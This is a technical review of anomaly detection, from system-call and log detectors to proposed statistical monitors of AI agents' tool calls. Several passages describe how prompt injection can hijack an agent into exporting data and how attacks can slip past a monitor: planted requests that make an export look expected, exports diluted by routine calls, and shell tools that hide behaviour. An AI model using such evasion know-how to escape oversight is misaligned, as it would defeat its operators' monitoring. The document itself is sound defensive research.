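Mutz and colleagues combined the scores with a Bayesian network rather than adding them up, which would treat every model as equally reliable and every score as independent evidence. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of conditional probabilities for each. In this one, the central variable is whether the call is normal or anomalous. Each model's score depends on this variable and on how far the model can be trusted, which is less if its training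 values varied widely. The network gives less weight to the character score when a string is short, because frequencies can't be estimated well from a few characters. Strange characters usually produce a strange structure, so the network links those two scores to avoid counting the same oddity twice. The researchers chose the probabilities by judgement before the tests. The system raises an alarm if the probability that a call is anomalous exceeds 50%.

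They tested it on a well-known set of recorded activity that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory prepared in 1999 for evaluating intrusion detectors. They trained the models on two weeks without attacks and tested them on two later weeks containing 25 attacks of the kind they aimed to detect.

| Method | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Table of call sequences | 3 | 208 |
| Sets of calls, ignoring order | 3 | 116 |
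| Nearest neighbours | 2 | 179 |
| Clustering | 12 | 158 |
| Argument models with Bayesian network | 0 | 39 |

Replacing the network with a simple sum of the scores roughly doubled the number of false alarms at the setting where the system caught every attack. Even so, most of the information came from the arguments.

The test favoured the method because all 25 attacks were buffer overflows, which feed a program more input than it has room for and often show up as a long, strange argument. Mutz and colleagues had also chosen their four models after studying how known attacks appear in arguments. They left out attacks that exploit a wrongly set permission, because these leak information through operations that look normal.

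The researchers also ran the system on their own group's mail server. After two days of training, it raised 15 false alarms in five days, out of 496,255 system calls. Three false alarms a day is tolerable for one server, but the same rate on each of hundreds of servers might not be. The trial included no attacks, so it gives no estimate of recall.

The system scores each call separately, so it ignores the order of calls. *Detecting Intrusions through System Call Sequence and Argument Analysis* (Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero, 2008) added a Markov model of the sequence to models of the arguments. An attacker who knows a program's profile can try to stay within it, but this is harder when the profile covers both order and arguments.

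### Predicting the next log entry

Many faults are easier to see in a program's log than in its system calls, because developers write log messages to explain what the program is doing. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treated a log as a kind of language and trained a neural network to predict the next entry.

DeepLog first separates the fixed text of each log entry from its parameters. "Took 0.61 seconds to deallocate network" becomes the log key "Took * seconds to deallocate network" and the value 0.61. An LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward along a sequence, then uses the last ten keys to assign a probability to each possible next key. DeepLog raises an alarm if the actual key is not among the nine most probable.

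For each key, a second LSTM predicts the parameters of the next entry, including the time since the previous entry. DeepLog raises an alarm if the prediction error is unusually large compared with the errors on normal data held back from training. A slow response can therefore trigger an alarm even when the entries appear in the usual order.

The main test used logs from HDFS, a system that stores large files in blocks across many computers. Each session contains all the log entries about one block. Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions and tested it on 553,366 normal and 15,200 abnormal ones. It raised 833 false alarms and missed 619 abnormal sessions, giving a false-positive rate of 0.15% and a recall of 96%.

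A much simpler baseline came close to these excellent results. Like the support agent's baseline, it only counted which key followed which. It raised 1,360 false alarms and missed 739 abnormal sessions. The HDFS logs contain only 29 different keys, so DeepLog's rule accepts nearly a third of them at every step.

The test of the parameter model was much smaller. The researchers slowed the network twice while a cloud system was creating virtual machines, and DeepLog flagged both slowdowns.

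A log from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer was far harder. Many of its log keys appeared only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, DeepLog found every anomaly but also flagged 40.1% of the normal entries. Training on the first 10% reduced this only to 38.2%, because the machine later produced messages it had not produced before.

When a user reports a false alarm, DeepLog updates its weights so that it rates the same pattern as more normal next time. Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who correctly reports every false alarm. The updates cut the false-positive rate from 40.1% to 1.7%, and DeepLog still found every anomaly. Even at 1.7%, such a user would have to identify roughly 74,000 false alarms in this log.

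### What the log benchmarks measure

Many researchers then built their own neural networks and often reported an F-measure above 0.9 on the same public logs. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) tested DeepLog and four other networks on four public datasets and concluded that the problem of detecting anomalies in logs was far from solved.

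Some researchers shuffled the log sequences before splitting them into training and test sets. The training set then contained sequences from after the test period, which a monitor in use could never have seen. On a log like Blue Gene/L's, shuffling hides the changes over time that make the task hard. Le and Zhang found that random selection gave unreasonably high accuracy. They also found that the networks tended to do worse on shorter sequences, and that a small number of wrong labels or badly parsed entries could reduce accuracy.

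The datasets are also very repetitive. According to *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), the 575,061 sessions in the HDFS data contain only 589 different combinations of event counts. 99.96% of sessions have the same event counts as at least one other, so a detector that ignores the order of events can't distinguish them. A detector can therefore score highly on these data by memorizing a few hundred patterns.

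Blue Gene/L has more variety, with 6,280 combinations among 47,479 windows of 100 lines, but its anomalies come in dense bursts. About 7% of its lines and about 10% of its windows are anomalous. If a window counts as anomalous when any of its lines is, the average anomalous window has about 73 anomalous lines. That many would be hard to miss, which fits DeepLog's perfect recall on this log. The difficult part was recognising that new messages could be harmless.

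In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) similarly found that most anomalies in six public datasets do not show up as an unusual order of events, and that simple methods can detect most of them. These benchmarks therefore cannot show whether a network that models long sequences is worth the added complexity.

Researchers have since become more careful about evaluation. *Try with Simpler* (2023) tests an improved version of a classical statistical method on three public datasets and two industrial ones, and counts the log events in each test set that never occurred in training. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* distinguishes models that see only training data from models that also use unlabelled test data. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) separates datasets with a label on each line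 from those with a label on each sequence, because a normal line inside an abnormal sequence would otherwise count as an anomaly. But researchers still use HDFS and Blue Gene/L as benchmarks in late 2026. Both datasets date from the 2000s, so good results on them are weak evidence about modern software and even weaker evidence about agents.

### Why operators rarely used it

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so much research on using anomaly detection to find network attacks had led to so few working systems. Most network operators still relied on descriptions of known attacks.

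Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter, for instance, learns from both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity. They also argued that mistakes do far more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation does a shop little harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Axelsson had argued a decade earlier that most alarms will be false because attacks are so rare.

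Sommer and Paxson used "semantic gap" to mean the difference between reporting that activity is unusual and telling operators what they need to know, which is whether it is harmful. They added that normal network traffic varies enormously and that researchers have little realistic data to test on. They advised keeping a detector's task narrow and being able to explain why the chosen data should reveal the attacks it targets.

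Much of this applies less strongly to system calls, because network traffic mixes the activity of many programs and people, whereas Forrest and colleagues monitored one program at a time. The argument about the semantic gap applies to both. For example, Mutz and colleagues' system flagged the first login of a new user, and only someone who knew the user could tell that the login was legitimate.

### Where the practice worked

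The best results came from narrow programs. In Mutz and colleagues' main test, the system detected all 25 attacks, but they all targeted four small tools, such as one that ejects disks. These tools made 5,247 system calls in total and produced no false alarms. All 39 false alarms came from three network services, including `sendmail`, which together made 122,388 calls. None of the attacks targeted these services, so the test does not show how well the system would detect attacks on them. In Warrender and colleagues' comparison, `sendmail` was also among the programs with the most false positives, which the researchers attributed to its size and complexity.

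The software also had to stay the same. Forrest and colleagues made a new baseline for each version and configuration of `sendmail`. Some of the tampered programs in the 1999 study were easy to detect because the intruder had installed a different version from the original. A legitimate upgrade would presumably have raised the same alarm. Log monitors also face this problem. Le and Zhang cite a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of the logs had changed in the latest version.

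Finally, the models depended on the program doing much the same work over time. Warrender and colleagues had data on the same version of `lpr` from two universities, covering two weeks at one and fifteen months at the other. All four methods gave more false positives on the longer record, and the researchers suspected that the network and what people printed had changed more during that period.

Du and colleagues compared two workloads on one cloud system. In the first run, a script created and deleted virtual machines, with a random number of stops, pauses and suspensions in between. In the second, it only created and deleted them. A method that looks for fixed relations between event counts found every anomaly in both runs, but only 2% of its alarms were genuine in the varied run, compared with 83% in the regular one. Another method, which looks for unusual variation in the counts, found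 99% of the anomalies in the varied run but 2% in the regular one. DeepLog did well in both. However, even the varied workload followed a pattern fixed in the script, so the runs did not test DeepLog on a routine that changed.

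## How would the same kind of model be built for an agent's tool calls?

For an agent, it makes more sense to treat each tool as a method than to treat the whole language model as one. Thaller and colleagues expected their approach to work on programs with AI components. They treat such a component as one more method with inputs and outputs, so it makes no difference whether a formula or a trained model computes the BMI. This works poorly for an agent because the language model would be a single method that takes in a long text and returns another, and the tool calls would be details in that text.

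The translation below adapts the model to an agent's tool calls. It is new, and no one seems to have published a test of all of it, though researchers have tested its simplest part, the order of the calls.

### From methods to tools

| Program | Agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Agent, or one of its workflows | the support agent, or its handling of billing complaints |
| Method | Tool | `read_ticket` |
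| Parameters | Arguments | ticket number 90212 |
| Return value | Response | "I see two charges for May" |
| Calling method | Preceding call | `search_tickets` |
| Fields | Text the agent has read so far | its instructions and the customer's message |
| Source code | Tool definitions and past traces | the list of four tools |

The preceding call has to replace the caller in the model because the language model makes every call, so conditioning on the caller would add no information. The preceding call helps separate different uses of the same tool. In the log of the double charge, the first search is for a customer's open tickets, and the search after reading a ticket is for solved cases with similar wording. A model that mixed the two would describe neither well, much like the model that mixed adults' and adolescents' weights.

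The loosest match is between a method's fields and a language model's input text. Static analysis can list the fields a method uses, but a language model processes all of its input text at every step, and the log does not show which part led to the tool call. The statistical model below therefore leaves this text out, which is its biggest simplification.

Tool definitions replace part of what the source code provided. They give the name and type of each argument and sometimes a list of permitted values, but they do not include the order in which tools are called, which has to come from traces. Liu and colleagues recover their levels of tools from traces, starting from the earliest position at which each tool occurs in any recorded path. However, they then check new sessions against rules for each sequence of tools instead of calculating probabilities.

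### The probability of a session

The probability of a session is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything that came before. Nobody has enough traces to estimate these directly, because almost every session soon has a history that no other session shares. The simplified model keeps only the preceding call:

P(τ) = P(end | aₘ) · ∏ₜ P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁) · P(uₜ | aₜ, aₜ₋₁) · P(oₜ | aₜ, uₜ)

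As before, aₜ is the tool called in step t, uₜ its arguments and oₜ its response, and a₀ marks the start of the session. The three factors inside the product are the next-tool, argument and response terms. The factor before the product is the probability that the session ends after its last call. Without it, a session that stops before the agent has replied would look normal.

The argument and response terms together correspond to Thaller's model of a method. The response term describes the tool more than the agent, so a surprising response may only mean that the ticket database has a fault. Thaller's approach should carry over best to this term, because most tools are ordinary programs.

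The formula omits some important dependencies, including where an argument's value came from. The support agent read ticket 90212 because a search had just returned that number, but a ticket number that no search had returned would look equally normal under the formula. An engineer can fix this by adding to the argument term a category that records whether a value first appeared in the task, in an earlier response or in neither.

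### What is easy to model and what is not

Simple models are enough for much of a session. An engineer can count calls and failures, measure the size of each response and how long it took, and tabulate arguments that take few values, such as a ticket's status. Sorting response sizes into bands (under 1 KB, 1 to 10 KB and so on) turns them into categories too. Each band then has an actual probability, which avoids the problems with densities, but someone still has to choose the bands. Simple counts also work for groups of agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends baselines for the rate of messages between agents, how often each workflow runs, response times, and errors for each pair of agents.

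Another simple and especially useful way to categorize calls is by whose data they touch. In *agentnorm*, the developer supplies a function that returns the owner of the data in each call. The library then checks whether the session was entitled to that owner's data, which requires no history. If the owner is unknown, the library assumes that the access was allowed, because its developers consider a false alarm worse than a missed violation. On the IT platform from which they extracted the library, this check exposed a real leak, in which an agent working for one client returned another client's data because the language model could freely set the argument that identified the client.

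Free text is harder to encode. Thaller's prototype assigns a number to each distinct text it finds and encodes that number. This suits a variable with a few fixed texts, but almost every reply by a support agent is new, and two replies with neighbouring numbers may not be similar. The usual alternative is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

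*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that embeds every step of an agent's work and sorts the steps into clusters. In the simplest version, each new step joins the nearest cluster, and a language model names each cluster after reading a small sample. The monitor can then treat clusters as categories and count them as it counts tool names. Replies, for example, might fall into clusters such as "explains a charge" and "asks for details". Dar mentions anomaly detection as a possible use.

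If a monitor assigns every text to the nearest cluster, even a very strange reply gets an ordinary label. The monitor should therefore treat the distance to the cluster's centre as a separate measurement. Dar also warns that long blocks of code can distort the clusters, and that old clusters may fit new behaviour badly. Taxi has an experimental alternative in which a small model classifies texts using written definitions of the categories, with "none of these" as an option.

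Embeddings could also improve the next-tool term. *TRACER* (2026), a method that helps agents find the right tool, compares an embedding of the conversation so far with a stored one for each possible next tool, and turns the similarities into probabilities. If the similarity is 0.6 for `reply`, 0.3 for `search_tickets` and negative for `export_data`, the probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A monitor could do the same to make an export less surprising when the customer has asked for a copy of their data. But an attacker can write part of the conversation, and a planted request for an export would make the export look expected, so the monitor could miss the attack.

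### What agents' logs contain

A monitor can only model what the log records. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its conventions for generative AI define common field names for agents' logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that, under these conventions, each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span, which is one timed step of a trace. The following table combines the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* with those in its fuller list, *Gen AI*.

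| What the monitor needs | What the conventions provide |
|---|---|
| Tool name | a recommended field |
| Whether the call failed | an error type, required if the call failed |
| Arguments | an optional field, off by default |
| Response | an optional field, off by default |
| Conversation, workflow and agent version | fields for all three, but not in the list for a tool call |
| Size of the response | no field |
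| Whose data the call touched | no field |
| Whether the agent had permission | no field |

The conventions leave out content by default because it is often large and may contain personal information. For busy systems, they recommend storing it separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. An operator who keeps the defaults can fit the next-tool term, failures and timing, but not the argument or response terms. Forrest and colleagues' baseline for system calls had much the same limits. The size of a response is easy to add, since the program that runs the tool can measure the text before discarding it. Recording whose data a call touched takes more work, because someone has to write a function for this for each tool.

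*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a much fuller entry for a tool call. It contains the session, the agent's plan, the permission it used, and labels for where the inputs came from and where the output went. The labels would supply the missing link between a ticket number and the search that returned it. To protect private data, the entry replaces the arguments and outputs with hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Matching hashes show that two values are the same, but different hashes don't show how similar the values are. A monitor could therefore recognise an argument it had seen before but could not compute an embedding from the hash.

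The conventions also leave out the agent's reasoning. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that they standardise records of models, agents and tools, but that their designers did not aim to capture why an agent acted.

The conventions are also still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI part in each release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. If an upgrade renames a field that the baseline uses, every session may look unfamiliar even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

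### Borrowing data from other agents

Even with a complete log, an agent may have too little history to estimate probabilities reliably. Suppose the software company also runs agents for sales and account management. Across all its agents, the call after `read_ticket` is `reply` with probability 0.60, `search_tickets` with 0.35 and `export_data` with 0.05. Of the 80 calls one agent has made immediately after `read_ticket`, 60 were `reply`, 20 were `search_tickets` and none were `export_data`.

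If nⱼ is the agent's count for next call j, n its total, gⱼ the group's probability and w the pooling weight, then partial pooling gives

P(j) = (nⱼ + w · gⱼ) / (n + w)

With a weight of 20, the agent's export probability is (0 + 20 × 0.05) / (80 + 20) = 0.01. The surprise of an export is therefore −ln(0.01) = 4.6 nats, where a nat is the unit of surprise for natural logarithms. A new agent has no counts, so it gets the group's probability of 0.05, which gives a surprise of 3.0 nats.

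| Next call | Established agent: probability | Surprise | New agent: probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reply` | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| `search_tickets` | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| `export_data` | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Without pooling, the established agent's export probability would be 0/80, so its first export would have infinite surprise. The total for that session would then also be infinite, however ordinary the rest of it was. The new agent's export probability would be 0/0, which is undefined.

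The formula also follows exactly from describing the unknown probabilities, before seeing any data, with a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1). Updating this distribution on the observed counts gives the same result as adding a fixed number of imaginary observations to each count. Schwab (2026), in *Marginal Log-Likelihood Increments under Dirichlet-Smoothed Markov Estimation*, explains a simpler version for business workflows such as loan applications. Schwab adds half an observation to every possible next step, while partial pooling adds w observations divided in the group's proportions.

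The difference matters most for new agents. If each of the three calls started with half an observation, every call by a new agent would have a probability of 1/3, and an export would score only 1.1 nats, the same as a reply. Pooling keeps the information that exports are rare across the company.

The weight can determine whether a call raises an alarm. For the established agent, an export scores 6.7 nats with a weight of 2, 4.6 with a weight of 20 and 3.3 with a weight of 200. Only the first exceeds the threshold of 5 from the earlier example, so engineers should set the threshold after choosing the weight. *agentnorm*'s developers varied the pooling strength over a 64-fold range, and the monitor still caught all 200 planted anomalies. They conclude that the anomalies were easy to detect, so the result gives little guidance on choosing a weight for harder cases.

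Some quantities should not be pooled. *agentnorm* pools response sizes, the order of calls and the use of unfamiliar tools, but not the number of calls in a session. An agent that sorts tickets may need three calls and one that writes reports may need forty, so an average would describe neither agent well. The library also keeps records of human users separate from those of agents.

### Tools that no agent has used

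Pooling does not help if the company adds a refund tool that no agent has ever called, because the group's probability for it is zero and the surprise is again infinite. The baseline has to reserve some probability for tools outside its list. If the group's model reserves 0.001 for any unlisted tool and scales down the other probabilities to make room, the established agent's first refund has a probability of (20 × 0.001) / 100 = 0.0002 and scores 8.5 nats. A new agent's first refund scores 6.9 nats. Both scores are high but finite, so an engineer can still compare the session with others.

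The reserved amount is partly a matter of judgement. *TRACER* adds a small constant to each observed probability before taking the logarithm, so that tools without an observed transition also get a finite score. Changing this constant from 0.001 to 0.000001 hardly affects which tool the method recommends, but in a monitor it would raise the surprise of an unseen call from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. Past data, such as the share of calls in which an agent used a tool for the first time, can guide the choice.

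### Sessions of different lengths

If ordinary calls average 0.8 nats of surprise, a harmless session of 50 calls scores 40 in total, while a hijacked session with three ordinary calls and one export scores 7.0. Ranking sessions by total surprise would put the long harmless one first.

Dividing by the number of calls fixes this example, with averages of 0.8 and 1.75, but an attacker could then hide the export among routine calls. In a session of 50 calls, the average would be only 0.88. Scoring each session by its largest single surprise avoids this, because the export scores 4.6 however many routine calls surround it. But longer sessions are more likely to include a rare, harmless call. If 0.5% of harmless calls exceed the threshold, and calls are independent, about 2.5% of harmless five-call sessions raise an alarm, compared with 22% of harmless 50-call sessions. A practical solution is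 to compare each session with harmless sessions of similar length.

Session length also affects how engineers judge the baseline. Averaging its errors over sessions gives a session with two transitions the same weight as one with ten, while averaging over transitions gives the longer session five times the weight. Schwab tested this on a log of 13,087 loan applications by measuring whether adding a given trace to the training data made the model better or worse. In one part of the log, changing the weighting reversed the result for 33.1% of the traces.

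### One total or several scores

Very different events can have the same total when the next-tool, argument and response terms are added together. In one case in the next table, a customer asks for a copy of their own records, which are unusually large. In the other, a planted instruction makes the agent export a few of another customer's records. In this hypothetical example, 0.2% of exports are that large and 0.2% involve another customer's data.

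| Part of the score | Customer's own large export | Small export of another customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Next tool is `export_data` | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Whose data | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Size of the response | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.8 | 10.9 |

The totals are almost equal, but the separate scores lead to different responses. An operator might dismiss the first alert after a quick check but would want to revoke the agent's access after the second.

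A total is even less reliable if it includes densities. Recording response sizes in bytes instead of kilobytes adds 6.9 nats (the logarithm of 1,000) to each call, so long sessions rank higher just because the unit changed. Densities can also produce negative surprises, and one like that of the median model in Thaller and colleagues' study can cancel most of the 4.6 nats added by an unexpected export.

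Separate scores create more chances for a false alarm. Five detectors that each flag 1% of harmless sessions will together flag up to 5%. *agentnorm* therefore divides one overall false-alarm limit among its detectors, so a limit of 1% leaves 0.2% for each. One drawback of these more informative alerts is that each detector needs a stricter threshold.

### A test of the next-tool term

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tested something close to the next-tool term on public agent traces. They reduced each message or tool call to a short label, such as the tool's name, and estimated the probability of each label given the preceding one. They added one to every count so that no probability would be zero. Using the preceding two labels instead of one lowered the average AUROC by 0.021, which gives some support to conditioning on the preceding call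 alone.

A classifier received five measures of surprise from each run, including the average per step, the largest single value and the change between the first and second halves. It also received other features, such as message lengths and error rates, and was trained on runs with known outcomes. On runs held back for testing, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 for telecom customer service and 0.80 for coding tasks. On a benchmark with labels for safe and unsafe behaviour, it reached 0.89.

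Checking only whether a run contained unfamiliar transitions gave an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Failed runs mostly used the same transitions as successful ones, so a table of permitted pairs like the one for `sendmail` would have missed the failures.

These results suggest that the order and frequency of calls carry useful information, but the classifier, unlike a baseline, learned from examples of failure. It also used inputs other than surprise, so we can't tell from its accuracy how well the next-tool term would work alone. The surprise scores left out the argument and response terms, which are the ones that would separate the two exports in the table above.

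## Is there enough fixed structure in what an agent does?

The structure assumption requires stable links between an agent's tools, but no code fixes the order of the support agent's calls. The agent chooses each call based on everything it has read so far. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that static analysis cannot determine what an agent will do, because a language model interprets the agent's natural-language instructions at run time. Any structure has to come from regularities in the agent's behaviour, and only traces can show how strong those regularities are.

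### Two ordinary tasks and one Markov chain

Suppose the support agent handles two kinds of task. Nine tenths of its sessions are complaints, in which it searches for the customer's ticket, reads it and replies. The rest are requests for a copy of the customer's data. These arrive through a web form that supplies the ticket number, so the agent reads the ticket without searching for it, exports the data and replies.

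A one-step Markov chain fitted to these sessions has only two uncertain points. A session starts with a search with probability 0.9 and with reading a ticket with probability 0.1. After reading a ticket, the agent replies with probability 0.9 and exports data with probability 0.1. Multiplying these gives the probability of each possible session:

| Session | Share of past sessions | Probability under the chain | Surprise |
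|---|---|---|---|
| search, read, reply | 90% | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| read, export, reply | 10% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| search, read, export, reply | none | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| read, reply | none | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The third row shows what a hijacked agent might do after reading an instruction planted in a complaint. This has never happened before, but the chain assigns it nine times the probability of a legitimate data request. Any threshold that flags the attack would therefore also flag every data request. The chain uses only the fact that the agent has just read a ticket. It does not use the start of the session, which reveals the task.

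Conditioning on the two preceding calls solves this example, because an export has never followed a search and a read. But if the agent usually reads two tickets in a row in both tasks, the two preceding calls are often both reads and don't distinguish the tasks. Conditioning on longer histories also takes much more data, because the baseline needs next-call probabilities for each sequence that occurs. With four tools, there are 16 possible pairs of preceding calls and 1,024 possible sequences of five.

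A separate chain for each task would also work if the monitor knew the task, but customers mix tasks. Someone who complains of a double charge may ask for a copy of their records in the same message, and the agent should then search, read, export and reply, in that order. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), which turns agents' logs into maps of business processes, assumes that every session sticks to the request in its first message. Its method can't split a session when the topic changes.

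In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) measured how much an agent's next tool call depends on the earlier ones. They recorded 6,014 calls in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and calculated the entropy of the next tool, a measure of how hard it is to predict. With no history, the entropy was 3.50 bits, equivalent to a choice among about eleven equally likely tools. Knowing the preceding call reduced it to 2.52 bits (about six tools), and knowing the two preceding calls reduced it to 1.93 bits (about four). Some links between tools were very strong; for example, `look_around` followed `go_to` 88.7% of the time.

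So this agent's behaviour has structure, but one preceding call captures only part of it. The figure for two calls probably exaggerates the gain, because the larger table has 3,914 more free parameters and would fit 6,014 calls somewhat better by chance. The improvement is still significant under Jia and Li's test, which accounts for the extra parameters. The shortage of data may also explain why Cho and colleagues' detector did slightly worse with two preceding labels than with one.

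### Does an agent repeat itself?

If an agent took a completely different path every time it was given the same task, no chain of any length would describe it well. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using three tools: one to search for documents, one to open them and one to submit an answer. Ten runs on the same question produced 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. (An earlier version of the paper reported 2.0 to 4.2.) Questions that took more steps tended to produce more distinct sequences.

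In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied agents with a wider set of tools, including email, a calendar and a product database. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. Fifteen tasks had clear instructions, such as scheduling a design review with Bob at a given time. The other four were deliberately ambiguous, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

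Yagubyan compared runs of the same task using two measures. Tool sequence similarity covers only the names and order of the tools. For two runs with tool sequences s and s′, it is

1 − EditDist(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose the support agent handles a complaint once with search, read, search, read, reply and once with search, read, reply. Deleting two calls from the longer sequence gives the shorter one, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

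Argument consistency compares two runs step by step, dividing the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both. If one run searches for customer 4417 with status "open" and the other searches for customer 4417 with status "all", they share one of three values, so the consistency is 1/3. Both measures are averages over all pairs of runs.

| Tasks | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
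|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Clear | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Yagubyan matched steps by position, so one extra call can lower the consistency score of every later step. In the complaint example, the third step compares a search with a reply and scores zero. Models also differed in how closely they kept to a sequence, with similarity ranging from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini.

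When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could therefore check just the first two calls against a reference run. However, even the tasks rated hard took only about three calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge. The result may not hold for an agent that makes fifty calls.

When a model's ten runs of a task had a sequence similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for other combinations of task and model. This doesn't mean that a single unusual run has probably failed, because similarity is measured across the ten runs and a hard task could cause both variety and failure. Argument consistency had no detectable link with success. Variation in arguments may be harmless to the user, but it makes monitoring harder, because attacks show mainly in content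 and the monitor has to distinguish a malicious argument from ordinary variation.

The study probably overstates how regular real agents are. Its simulated tools always returned the same response to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Yagubyan left long tasks to future work.

### Longer and more varied tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs in which agents tried to fix reported problems in open-source software. They ran each agent ten times on each of 500 problems and found that runs of the same agent on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, delayed the divergence but did not prevent it, because the software that runs the models introduces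 small numerical differences. But on Mehta's much shorter question-answering tasks, two of the four models followed a single sequence in all five runs at temperature zero.

A difference in wording can change what the agent does, though it doesn't always. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs on the web framework Django had identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one continued with "Let me search for" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the problem.

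The length of a run varies too. Mehta also gave the four models 50 coding problems, with five runs on each. Runs averaged 10.5 steps with GPT-5 and 81.8 with Gemini 3 Pro. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 17.7% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 68.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, so a check on the number of calls would be far more useful for Claude than for Llama.

Newer models have not removed this variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) paired three agent programs with two language models released in 2026, and had each of the six pairings try 52 times to improve a model that predicts flight delays. Quality typically varied more between identical runs than average quality varied between pairings. They measured results, not sequences of calls, so this is only indirect evidence that the agents took different routes.

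An operator fits a baseline to sessions on many tasks, so it also matters whether an agent works similarly across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, summarised 9,191 coding runs by 12 features, such as the number of steps and the share spent on editing. They trained a classifier to predict whether a run succeeded, and treated two runs as similar if the same features had influenced the prediction in the same way. For an agent using the largest Llama model, the average similarity was 0.35 between attempts at the same task but 0.07 across all its runs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was about 0.8 in both cases.

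An agent can therefore be fairly repeatable on one task without having a stable approach to others. The contrast between the models is less certain, because the Llama agents also used different surrounding software. The contrast disappeared when Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, which is closer to what a monitor would do, and all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54.

Coding sessions share a rough order. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that agents read and explore early, then increasingly run commands and edit files. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports the same pattern in sessions with real users. A hidden Markov model suits sessions like these because each hidden state can represent one phase.

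*AutoSpec* (2026) fitted a five-state model to the tool calls of eight agents working on verified software. The phase dominated by reading accounted for 16% of calls by Claude Opus 5.5 and 53% by GLM 5.3, so pooling their data would give an average that describes neither agent. The fit doesn't prove that there are five real phases, since a five-state model will divide any trace among five states.

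### One tool name for everything

Suppose the software company replaces the support agent's four tools with a shell, a program that runs any command the agent types. Reading one ticket and exporting every customer's records are now both calls to `bash`. The next tool is `bash` with probability 1, so every call has a surprise of zero. Browsers and code interpreters cause the same problem, because each allows an almost unlimited range of behaviour under one tool name.

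Coding agents already work largely this way. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, and 37.4% of them use the shell. In *SWE-chat* the share is over 45%. *TraceLab* (2026) found 54 different tools in sessions with Anthropic's Claude and 31 in sessions with OpenAI's Codex, but the three most common tools made up over 80% of calls for Claude and 95% for Codex. Even within the shell, both runs in the Django example used the same search command, with only the path changed.

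Operators have good reasons to give agents a shell instead of narrow tools, even though this removes most of the structure from the log. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 office tasks with either a list of narrow tools or only Bash, a widely used shell. With Bash alone, the agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher in a simulated software company and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on tasks from banking, consulting and law. The agents also used fewer tokens with Bash, which made them cheaper to run.

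Mak and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the model writes short programs that can call only the narrow tools. A monitor could log each of those calls by name, but the agents scored about 7 to 22 points lower than with Bash. The researchers recommend this option mainly where security or compliance rules require a fixed list of tools.

### Looking below the tool call

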